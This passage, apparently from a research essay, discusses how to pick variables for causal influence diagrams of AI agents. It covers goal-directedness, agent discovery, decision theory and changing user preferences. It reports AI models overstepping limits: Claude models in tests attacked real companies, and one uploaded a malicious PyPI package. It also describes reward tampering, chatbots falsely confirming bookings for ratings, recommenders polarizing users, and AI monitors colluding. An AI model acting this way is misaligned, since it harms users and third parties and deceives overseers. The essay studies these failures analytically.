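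Tokens, single messages and policies all pass, so the choice among them depends on what the diagram is for. A poor choice of nodes can hide incentives, as another of Kenton and colleagues' examples shows. In some reinforcement learning systems, an "actor" tries to pick actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward of each action accurately. The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a modeler could reasonably draw only the critic as an agent. The resulting diagram shows no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although the system as a whole is trying to influence both. The incentives appear if the modeler treats the actor and critic as one agent with one decision.

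Similarly, when developers score only a language model's finished replies, no token has its own score, so it is more natural to treat the whole reply, rather than each token, as a decision.

### Weights, policy and goal

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. Its policy supervenes on the weights and the surrounding software, which includes any hidden instructions and a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens. Changing that setting changes the policy without changing the weights. But the policy can't change while the weights and the software both stay fixed, so a graph shouldn't include all three as separate causes.

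Different weights can also give the same policy. For example, an engineer can swap two units in one layer of the network, along with their connections, without changing any output. Once the policy is fixed, these differences in weights do not affect what users read, so the policy is the better variable for studying effects on users. The weights may still matter for other effects, because two models with the same policy could respond differently to further training.

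Goals are harder because people define them in several ways. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it 80% of the time. They measure how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this behavior:

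1. Assign a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming that the mouse is perfectly competent.
3. Choose the policy that best predicts the mouse. Here it is the one that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
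4. Subtract the score for predicting moves by a coin flip, which is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behavior is equally predictable from the same utility.

A goal defined this way is a function of the policy and the environment. In a fixed environment, nobody could give the mouse a strong goal of getting cheese while making it move at random. So the goal and the policy are not distinct variables, and an arrow from one to the other would be a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the utility as a hypothesis that the modeler adds to predict behavior.

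The policy also doesn't determine a single goal. In one of their experiments, an agent on a 4-by-10 grid tries to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while its score for the best-fitting utility they could find stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal still predicted its behavior well.

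Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this kind of uncertainty is unavoidable. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. Their examples also show that a "goal" variable can easily break the rule that a variable's values must exclude one another. A tennis player who wants to win by a large margin also wants to win, so these two goals can't be values of one variable.

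The problem is smaller if researchers assign the goal. An assigned goal is text in the prompt, which researchers can change without changing the weights, so it is distinct from the policy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their capabilities toward a given goal, and finds that most don't use them fully. Researchers can also look for goals inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with probes, which are classifiers used to look for goal-related information in a model's internal activations. An internal state could be a cause of what the model writes, though it would still supervene on the weights, the software and the input.

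### Discovering agents by experiment

Modelers often just declare which variables belong to agents. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) treats a car's human driver, driving assistant and obstacle detector all as agents, although the detector's equation only copies whether there is an obstacle. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing what a group of agents caused with what it could have prevented. But the method starts from a given list of agent variables, so it can't show whether the detector is an agent in the same sense as the driver.

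Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

To express this in a causal graph, they give each variable V a second node, Ṽ, for the mechanism that sets how V depends on its parents. Setting V changes what happens on one occasion, while setting Ṽ changes the rule for every occasion, so an agent can learn about the change and adapt.

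Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but there is ice, so it ends up in the square it chose with probability .75 and in the opposite one otherwise. X is its final position. The cheese is on the right with probability .9, and the mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese. Choosing right succeeds with probability .75 × .9 + .25 × .1 = .70, and choosing left with probability .30. The procedure goes as follows:

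1. Take each pair of nodes, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. Among the ordinary variables, this gives D → X → U.
2. Do the same for the mechanisms. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse learns to go left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, the mouse also learns to go left, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃.
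3. Find out which variables the mouse values for their own sake. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so X matters only as a means. U has no effects to cut off, so the arrow from Ũ remains.
4. Check that the mouse adapts because of the consequences of its choice. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to where the cheese is.
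5. Label D as a decision, because its mechanism has an incoming arrow that passed both checks. Label U as a utility, because that arrow comes from its mechanism. Label X as a chance node.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that every agent plays optimally and that separate agents have separate utilities.

By this test, a trained system with a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if those effects had been different. The car's obstacle detector isn't an agent by itself, but it may be one together with the engineers, who would have designed it differently.

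Language models complicate this, because a model with frozen weights may act differently when told that its actions now have different effects. Whether its policy has adapted depends on how the modeler treats the instructions. If the policy is a rule for responding to every possible text, the instructions are an input and the rule hasn't changed. If the modeler counts the instructions as part of what fixes the policy, the policy has adapted.

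Kenton and colleagues acknowledge more generally that labels such as "decision" and "utility" are meaningful only relative to the variables in the model. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and correctness as a utility. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because somebody would have built it differently for another temperature scale. If the modeler leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

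Their advice on choosing variables includes several of the tests from earlier sections, such as Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement of logical independence. They add that it should be clear how to measure and set each mechanism as well as each variable, and they warn that the level of detail can affect whether the algorithm finds an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton and colleagues' framework doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeler can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. When a situation repeats, Kenton and colleagues interpret a mechanism change as applying to every round, and an ordinary intervention as applying to one round after learning has finished. This works for a mouse in a maze, but is harder to apply to an AI model that performs a task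 once.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a stronger conclusion. They take four conditions for agency from the philosophical literature and argue that checking each one requires a prior choice:

- **A boundary between the system and its surroundings.** The boundary of a learning system could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on the choice. For a language model, if the random number generator is outside the boundary, the model's decision is a set of probabilities and not a token.
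- **Being the source of its own actions.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that the variables in a causal model determine which agents it contains.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Also, a utility that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior.
- **Adapting its outputs to its inputs.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs. This is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

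Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame and describe the choices as arbitrary. On their view, a thermostat is an agent relative to some frames and not others, and there is no further fact about whether it is one. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof for later work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

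One reply is that having several frames to choose from doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Some frames are worse than others because their variables overlap or have ambiguous effects. The verdicts in the thermometer example differ but don't contradict each other, since each label correctly identifies a variable that somebody chose or aimed at. Kenton and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a frame, but their advice would be pointless if every frame were equally good. Whether a cause is direct also depends on the set of variables, yet people can still be wrong about how a doorbell works.

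Another reply is that a person and a person holding a stick may simply be two different systems, so that whether each is an agent is a separate question. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest only on where the boundary is drawn.

The argument about goals seems weaker than the others. A utility of zero everywhere is consistent with every policy, but it predicts none of them better than chance, so it scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Preferring goals that predict behavior is itself an extra principle, as Abel and colleagues can answer, but scientists need some such principle to draw any conclusion from data. If relying on one made agency frame-dependent, most scientific claims would be frame-dependent too.

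*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency depends on choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the choices specify what is under study, and it compares systems only under matching choices. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that if an outside agent has to define the boundary between a system and its surroundings, an infinite regress follows, presumably because that agent needs a boundary too. Abel and colleagues could avoid the regress by treating a frame as a description that exists whether or not anybody uses it.

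### Two copies of one model

Suppose two copies of a model negotiate with each other. An engineer can overwrite one copy's message without touching the other's, so their messages are separate variables. But if both copies have the same weights and software, their policies can't differ, so a graph with a policy node for each copy fails independent manipulability. The graph should have one policy node, with an arrow to each copy's messages.

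As with the train and its two tracks, this depends on what the modeler holds fixed. If the model allows for an engineer retraining only one copy, each copy needs its own policy node, and the original weights are a common cause of both policies.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, examine a similar case, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. As an example, suppose that each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. "Changing the agent's policy" can then mean two things:

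- Under a physical intervention, somebody changes the program that one agent's code compiles into. The twin's program stays the same.
- Under a logical intervention, the code compiles differently everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too.

Decision theories differ in which calculation they recommend to the agent:

| Theory | Expected utility the agent maximizes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Under a physical intervention on its action | Defect |
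| Evidential decision theory | Given the evidence that it takes the action | Cooperate |
| Functional decision theory | Under a logical intervention on its policy | Cooperate |

Causal decision theory treats the twin's choice as fixed, so defecting gives a payoff one higher whatever the twin does. Evidential decision theory treats cooperating as evidence that the twin also cooperates, so it compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. Functional decision theory makes the same comparison because it treats choosing a policy as choosing for both agents.

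MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version of causal decision theory that chooses a policy instead of an action. It still defects, because under a physical intervention the twin's policy doesn't change. So the result depends on whether the two agents share the decision node, not just on whether that node is a policy.

MacDermott and colleagues' graph for the logical reading has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's. By the test of distinctness, the two policies look like one variable under two names, so a single policy node would be clearer. MacDermott and colleagues point out a more serious problem with logical interventions, which is that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn their effects from observation and experiment.

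For language models, a physical intervention can serve some of the same purpose. If both copies load their weights from one file, a developer can change both policies by editing the file and observe what happens. But a copy that is choosing its next message can't edit the file, and causal models don't settle whether it should reason as if its choice determined what the other copy does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises a related doubt about causal decision theory, which represents the agent's action as an atomic node. The paper grants that this representation may be a useful computational shortcut, but questions whether it identifies the best action.

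The question matters in practice because some safety proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another, assuming that each does better by exposing the others' misbehavior. MacDermott and colleagues warn that some decision theories would let such systems collude. A diagram with separate decision nodes for two copies of a system and no shared policy node wouldn't show this possibility. MacDermott and colleagues also note that earlier work on incentives assumed causal decision theory, and that agents with other decision theories face different incentives.

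When a human and a robot share one utility, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which the researchers consider an error. That result would be easier to defend for two copies that share a policy as well as a utility.

### The edge of the environment

Modelers also have to decide how much of an agent's surroundings to include. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve secret information, called a flag, from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

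In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user at the simulated target would periodically install a software package that didn't exist yet. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

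A diagram of the intended test would have the path

prompt → actions → simulated network → flag → score.

It has no node for real companies and none for the internet connection, because the designers took the connection to be closed. Let A = 1 if the model attacks systems outside the simulation, C = 1 if the connection is open, and H = 1 if the attack reaches a real company. As a simplification,

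H = min(A, C).

If C is always 0, H is always 0, and leaving out both variables does no harm. But C was 1, so H depended on what the model did.

The connection and what the prompt says about it also need separate nodes. "The model is told it has no internet access" and "the model has no internet access" can be true or false in all four combinations. A diagram with one node for both can't represent what happened. Test designers may sometimes want the model to have internet access (C = 1). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

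The conditions for an apt model allow a node for the connection but don't clearly require one. McDonald's rule about mediators requires only variables that lie between two others, and the connection doesn't, because nothing the AI model did caused it to be open. A rule that admits only serious possibilities would include the connection if a misconfiguration was a serious possibility, but engineers and test designers might disagree about whether it was. Halpern's result that a non-cause stays a non-cause assumes that omitted variables behaved normally, and the connection did not behave normally.

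A practical remedy would be for the designers to list every claim the model is told about its surroundings in a test and give each one its own node, since any of them could be false. They should also list what the model isn't told. None of the four prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead significantly less often.

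The missing node explains how the attacks could reach real companies, but only partly why the models carried them out. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief and that they had acted recklessly.

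Anthropic based this partly on experiments that amount to interventions on what the model observes. The researchers edited the evidence at a chosen point in the transcript of Mythos 5's run and let the model continue. When they added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificates, just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original upload method, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

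"Showing the model that its environment is real" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because a certificate and an explicit statement both do this but had very different effects on the model's behavior. A node for the evidence would need at least three values: no sign that the environment is real, suggestive signs, and an outright statement.

The timing of a message also mattered. A reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A single node for "the model has been told the scope" would not capture this difference. Anthropic cautions that edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original tests, and that some of the misbehavior in the reruns may come from the model continuing what it had already started.

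## Nodes for rewards and users

An influence diagram needs a node for what the agent pursues. In the chatbot diagram this is the user's rating, which can mean either how well the reply meets the user's standards or the number that software writes to a database when the user clicks a button. The two usually agree. But an engineer can edit the number without changing anything else, while changing how well the reply meets the user's standards requires changing the reply, the standards or the facts the reply is about.

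### Defined rewards and stored rewards

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this difference with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step its reward is

reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

With two diamonds and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 1. If "reward" simply means the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks, no intervention can set it to 5 while those objects stay there. The reward is then related to the two counts as total cholesterol is to HDL and LDL, so a variable set that contains the reward and both counts fails independent manipulability.

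In a working system, a program calculates the reward and passes the number to the agent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues represent the program's settings with two switches on the grid, a for diamonds and b for rocks, each at +1 or −1:

observed reward = a × diamonds + b × rocks

The designers want a = 1 and b = −1, but the switches start the wrong way round. The agent can flip a switch by standing on it, or set both switches to their intended settings by visiting the user's square. An agent that maximizes the observed reward sets both switches to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Collecting two diamonds and one rock then gives an observed reward of 3, although the designers intended a reward of 1.

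The observed reward passes the test because flipping a switch changes it without moving the rocks or diamonds. The agent can also flip the switches, so the path action → switches → observed reward admits an instrumental control incentive on them. A diagram whose only utility is the intended reward has no such path. It therefore implies that the agent has no reason to touch the switches, which is false for any agent that trains on the observed reward.

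Even a modeler who uses the observed reward can miss reward tampering by merging nodes. The usual model of such an agent, a Markov decision process, has only states, actions and rewards. The state can include the switch settings along with the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and the model will still predict the agent's behavior correctly. But its only path is then action → state → reward, so flipping a switch and fetching a diamond are both just ways to reach a state with higher reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that a standard Markov decision process isn't enough to determine whether an agent is tampering with its reward. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the designers assumed about it, in this case that the agent would neither step on the switches nor avoid the user.

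An agent can also tamper with the information that the reward function receives. In a second grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and then walk to the goal area. The diagram therefore needs a node for the relation between the world and the observation. The modeler again has to decide which changes count as tampering, since an agent also changes what it sees when it turns its head.

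One remedy is to have the agent judge possible futures by the reward function it has now. Flipping a switch later then earns it nothing directly. But if the agent foresees that its later choices will follow the later switch settings, it has a reason to keep the settings as they are, through the path

action → later switches → later action → later state → reward.

In the first grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its later choices will follow the current settings has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the switches and the agent gathers diamonds. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption would fail if, for example, an agent could win other agents' cooperation by letting them see it change its reward function.

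### Why a diagram can include a defined utility

Many influence diagrams use a defined utility, such as the number of diamonds or a firm's profit. This looks like the mistake of giving Martha's greeting and her loud greeting separate variables, but it does less harm. No arrows leave a utility node, so nobody has to ask what would happen if the utility changed while its parents stayed the same.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't depend on this either. It replaces the value of some other variable, such as the user's opinion, and recalculates the utility, which works equally well whether the last step is a physical process or plain arithmetic. The criterion also applies to the utility node itself, and Everitt and colleagues list clicks among the nodes on which their recommender has such an incentive. In that case, we only need to check whether another decision would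 have given a different utility, which requires no impossible intervention.

The justification no longer holds when something responds to the number. If a company retrains its chatbot whenever average ratings fall, the average rating has an effect, and the variable has to be the stored number. The justification also fails for the procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to discover agents, because their proof assumes that an experimenter can make a variable depend on its parents in any way and then see whether the agent adapts. An experimenter can do this to a reward program by editing its code, but doing it to "the number of diamonds" would only change what the phrase means.

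Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, starts with a causal graph of ordinary variables and treats utility as a function of their values. In his example, an antibiotic affects symptom relief and the chance of an adverse reaction, and both of these affect the length of a hospital stay and the patient's welfare. Only then does he add a value node for each variable that matters for its own sake, with arrows from that variable and from each of that variable's direct effects. The node for symptom relief therefore has arrows from symptom relief, length of stay and welfare. The total utility is the sum of the value nodes.

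The arrows come from a principle that reverses the causal Markov condition. Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is settled:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

He argues that, given a variable's direct effects, its value shouldn't depend on anything else in the graph except its own causes. Suppose some patients have a risk factor for the adverse reaction. A doctor judging what the antibiotic adds can ignore the risk factor if they already know whether the reaction will happen. Otherwise they still have to consider it, because it changes the probability of the reaction.

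An arrow into one of Vassend's value nodes means that the variable is an input to part of the utility function. He describes such an arrow as direct influence, but his construction never requires anyone to intervene on a value node. The construction can also show incentives that a simpler diagram leaves out. Suppose only symptom relief matters for its own sake. Its value node still has an arrow from length of stay, because relief may be worth more to a patient who goes home sooner. The diagram therefore allows for an incentive to change the length of stay, which a diagram with a single arrow from symptom relief to utility would rule out.

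The principle holds only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two variables in it, a condition Vassend calls value sufficiency. For example, someone may think the value of orange juice has nothing to do with their medication until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Value sufficiency can call for nodes that McDonald's rule about mediators doesn't, because a shared effect need not lie between two variables already in the model. Suppose a chatbot's advice to quit a job and the user's savings together determine whether the user can pay the rent. A diagram without a node for the rent makes the value of the advice look independent of the savings.

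### Three descriptions of one user

Choosing nodes for the user can be harder than choosing them for the reward. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an assistant tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user can't see. Its training reward is the user's rating, which depends on whether the user believes the trip is booked.

Suppose a modeler uses a single node for this belief, with B = 1 if the user believes the trip is booked. The user asks for confirmation exactly when they doubt it, so Q = 1 − B. The assistant reassures the user exactly when they ask, so R = Q. The user believes the reassurance, so B = R. Substituting gives B = 1 − B, which has no solution, even though the user simply had doubts, asked and stopped doubting. The equations fail because B stands for the user's belief both before and after the reassurance. The undated fire in the story of the careless camper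 has the same fault.

A modeler can break the cycle by deleting an arrow. Deleting the arrow from reply to belief makes belief a fixed background fact about the user, so the diagram wrongly rules out any incentive to change it. Deleting the arrow from belief to question leaves that incentive possible, but the diagram no longer represents what the question reveals about the user's doubts.

Two dated nodes solve the problem:

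belief before → question → reply → belief after → rating

Another arrow goes from the earlier belief to the later one. The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the later belief because a path runs from the reply through that belief to the rating. It rules out such an incentive on the earlier belief because no path leads there from the reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up with probability .9 if they end up believing the trip is booked and .3 if they end up believing the booking failed. After a failed booking, a false confirmation gets a thumbs-up with probability .9 and an honest report with probability .3. If the assistant gave the false confirmation but the user had the belief that an honest report would have produced, the probability would be .3 instead of .9. Because these probabilities differ, the assistant's incentive to control the user's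 later belief is actual and not just possible.

This incentive isn't always an incentive to deceive. If the booking had worked, the assistant would have the same reason to make the user believe that it had, and it would be telling the truth. To separate the two cases, the diagram needs a node for whether the booking worked. It doesn't need a "false belief" node, which would overlap with the nodes for the user's belief and the booking.

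In the third description, one node called "reaction" stands for everything the user thinks and does after reading the reply. It has four values, one for each combination of later belief and thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The values exclude each other and cover every case. The node is distinct from the question and the reply. Anyone who can set both the belief and the rating can set the node, and each of its values determines the rating.

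| Description of the user | Result of the tests | Incentive to change the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| One undated belief | Fails: the graph has a cycle and the equations may have no solution | The path criterion doesn't apply |
| Belief before and belief after | Passes | Possible for the later belief, ruled out for the earlier one |
| One node for the whole reaction | Passes | The diagram can't express it |

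The merged diagram does admit an incentive on the reaction as a whole. But any agent that wants a good rating has an incentive to get a good reaction, so a safety researcher learns nothing new from this. To isolate the belief, the researcher would have to change it and let the rating respond, but the merged model has no equation for how the rating depends on the belief.

McDonald's rule about mediators doesn't force a modeler to separate the two. The rule requires a model to include partial mediators but lets it omit full ones, and the belief in the numerical example is a full mediator because the reply affects the rating entirely through it. Leaving out full mediators is sensible when the question is which event caused which. But an instrumental control incentive on a variable is an incentive to use it as a mediator, so a modeler looking for incentives can't leave out full mediators as a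 rule.

### Redescription and redesign

Merging the two belief nodes into one reaction node removes an incentive from the diagram but does not change the assistant. Each reply gets the same rating as before, so training produces the same behavior, including the false confirmations.

Developers who want to remove the incentive itself have to change the reward. The redesigned recommender, for example, gets its reward from clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. Developers could try training the chatbot in the same way, on ratings predicted from what the user believed before the reply.

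Suppose that a user who stays unsure whether the trip is booked gives a thumbs-up half the time, whatever the assistant writes. Under the new reward, the false confirmation and the honest report both earn .5, so the assistant gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. Because the assistant gets no credit for what users come to believe, it has no reason to inform them, which is a serious drawback if informing people is its job.

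A modeler can distinguish a redesign from a redescription by checking whether any reward has changed. Rewarding the predicted rating lowers the reward for the false confirmation from .9 to .5, while merging the nodes changes no reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction between ability and motive, and an agent needs both to have an instrumental goal to influence something. Rewarding the predicted rating removes the motive but not the ability, while merging the nodes removes neither.

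The motive can shape behavior over a series of decisions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation of a recommender trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned to polarize users with its early recommendations so that its later ones could cater to the polarization and succeed more consistently.

The redesign is harder to carry out for a chatbot than for a recommender. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually. This works because people decide whether to click before the post can do much to change their minds. But chatbot users rate a reply after reading it, so even a single reply's rating reflects the belief that the reply produced. Developers could instead ask for ratings from someone who can see the booking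 error, which would make the false confirmation a poor strategy while still rewarding the chatbot for informing people.

Kenton and colleagues also found that the ordinary graph of the redesigned recommender is the same for two different systems. In the first system, engineers train the click predictor on past data from users who had already seen recommendations. If people started to respond to recommendations differently, the data would change, which would change the predictor and then the policy that training produces. The policy would therefore adapt to the way recommendations change people's opinions, which the redesign is supposed to prevent. In the second system, engineers build the predictor by a procedure that breaks this chain.

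They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the mechanisms of all variables other than decisions are independent, so that a change in how people form opinions wouldn't also change how the system calculates its utility. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when developers build a reward from data on the people the system influences. Most chatbot rewards come from such data. A modeler therefore needs to know both which variables the utility depends on and how the developers obtained it.

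An agent may also act as if it had an incentive on a variable when it has none. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of the work on recommenders, warns that an incentive on one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another. If the chatbot's reward depended on the user's mood but not on their belief about the trip, the assistant might still tell them that a failed booking had gone through, because good news improves people's moods.

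### Preferences that change

Calculating the reward from the user's earlier beliefs assumes that those beliefs, and the preferences that go with them, are the right standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person's cognitive state, θ, as a variable that can change over time and that an AI system can influence. Each value of θ has its own reward function, which scores the system's actions as a person in that state would.

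In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He scores this at −100 at first, but at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If each step gets the score Bob gives it at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, against his original wishes.

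The nodes in the diagram can stay the same while the arrows into the utility change, depending on which of Bob's states does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a weakness in each. Five of them show the range:

| Who scores the system's actions | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each step | The system may change the person to get higher scores later |
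| The person as they are at the end | The system gains from any influence that leaves the person approving, even within a single step |
| The person as they were at the start | The system may hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person develop beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
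| Every state the person could reach, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the system had done nothing | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Standard training from human feedback and the chatbot's ratings both resemble the second row, because people judge an output after they have seen it. Ratings predicted from earlier beliefs belong in the third row. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, since by then he would ask to stay as he is.

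The third row also has a surprising result. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that uses his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, although Derek, once a poet, scores every further step at −10. Suppose the utility depends only on Derek's initial preferences and on whether he is a poet. Then his later preferences lie on no path to the utility in the diagram, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them. They still change as a side effect of the best policy.

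Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which there is an incentive to influence a person's reward function if every optimal policy makes it develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. By this definition, there is an incentive to change Derek's preferences. A developer who worries about what happens to Derek needs this broader definition, but to use it they have to define what doing nothing means. For a chatbot, it could mean refusing to reply, giving a bland reply or not existing, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to specify in practice.

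### Preference, wellbeing and trust

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function informally as the output of the best available method for learning what the person would approve of at that moment. This definition makes the reward function measurable, but the result also reflects the person's beliefs, moods, hunger and mistakes. For example, a method that assumes people choose rationally may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. They therefore write "cognitive state" instead of "preference," and they take no position on which changes in cognitive state count as real changes in preference.

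The mixture makes "preference" an ambiguous variable for some purposes. Suppose that Alice turns down fast food today, either because she is worried about her health or because she has just eaten lunch. Both reasons have the same effect on her next order but different effects on what she orders next week, because her hunger will return by itself while the worry may last. Her response to an assistant that soothes her fears about her health also depends on the reason. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant trained on her eventual satisfaction behaves this way. So "Alice doesn't want fast food" has a determinate effect on her next order but not on later ones, just as total cholesterol can have a determinate effect on one disease and not on another.

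A node for Alice's whole cognitive state removes this ambiguity, because it includes everything that affects how she evaluates things. But nobody can measure it completely, and it doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow the Alice who asked it to refuse fast food or the Alice who later asks for some. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that adding θ to the state in their own model doesn't settle whose evaluation counts.

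Wellbeing is a worse choice of variable, because people disagree about what it is. Becoming a poet raises Derek's wellbeing if wellbeing means getting what one most wants, but lowers it if wellbeing means being happy. "Set Derek's wellbeing to high" could therefore mean making him a poet or keeping him from becoming one, and there is no agreed list of the ways to realize it. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still debate what welfare is for people whose preferences change. A developer can use a narrower variable, such as how satisfied users say they are a month later, as long as nobody mistakes it for wellbeing in general.

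Whether trust is ambiguous as a variable depends on the outcome being modeled. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait wins clicks now but makes users lose faith in the quality of the recommendations, so they click less later. Trust here means only the expectation that a recommendation will be good, and it has a fairly clear effect on clicks. Trust in a chatbot could mean believing that it is accurate, believing that it means well, or being out of the habit of checking its replies. These might all raise its ratings by the same amount, but they would have different effects on whether the user notices a false confirmation. For example, a user who believes that the chatbot means well may still check the booking. A diagram of ratings can therefore use a single trust node, while a diagram of the harm from false replies probably needs several.

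A modeler may also want a node for "satisfaction," meaning how well what people get matches what they want. Preferences and outcomes determine its value, so it can't be an ordinary cause alongside them, but it can be a utility. The diagram then has a path from the system's decision through the user's preferences to satisfaction. Although satisfaction is only a defined quantity, the system has a real incentive to change what people want, because doing so can improve the match.

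### The evaluator and the AI in one diagram

Friedl and colleagues' diagrams for question-answering systems have narrower variables, most of which easily pass the tests. For example, facts about the weather and measurements of it are separate nodes. An anemometer can jam and report no wind on a windy day, so the wind and the reading can take any combination of values.

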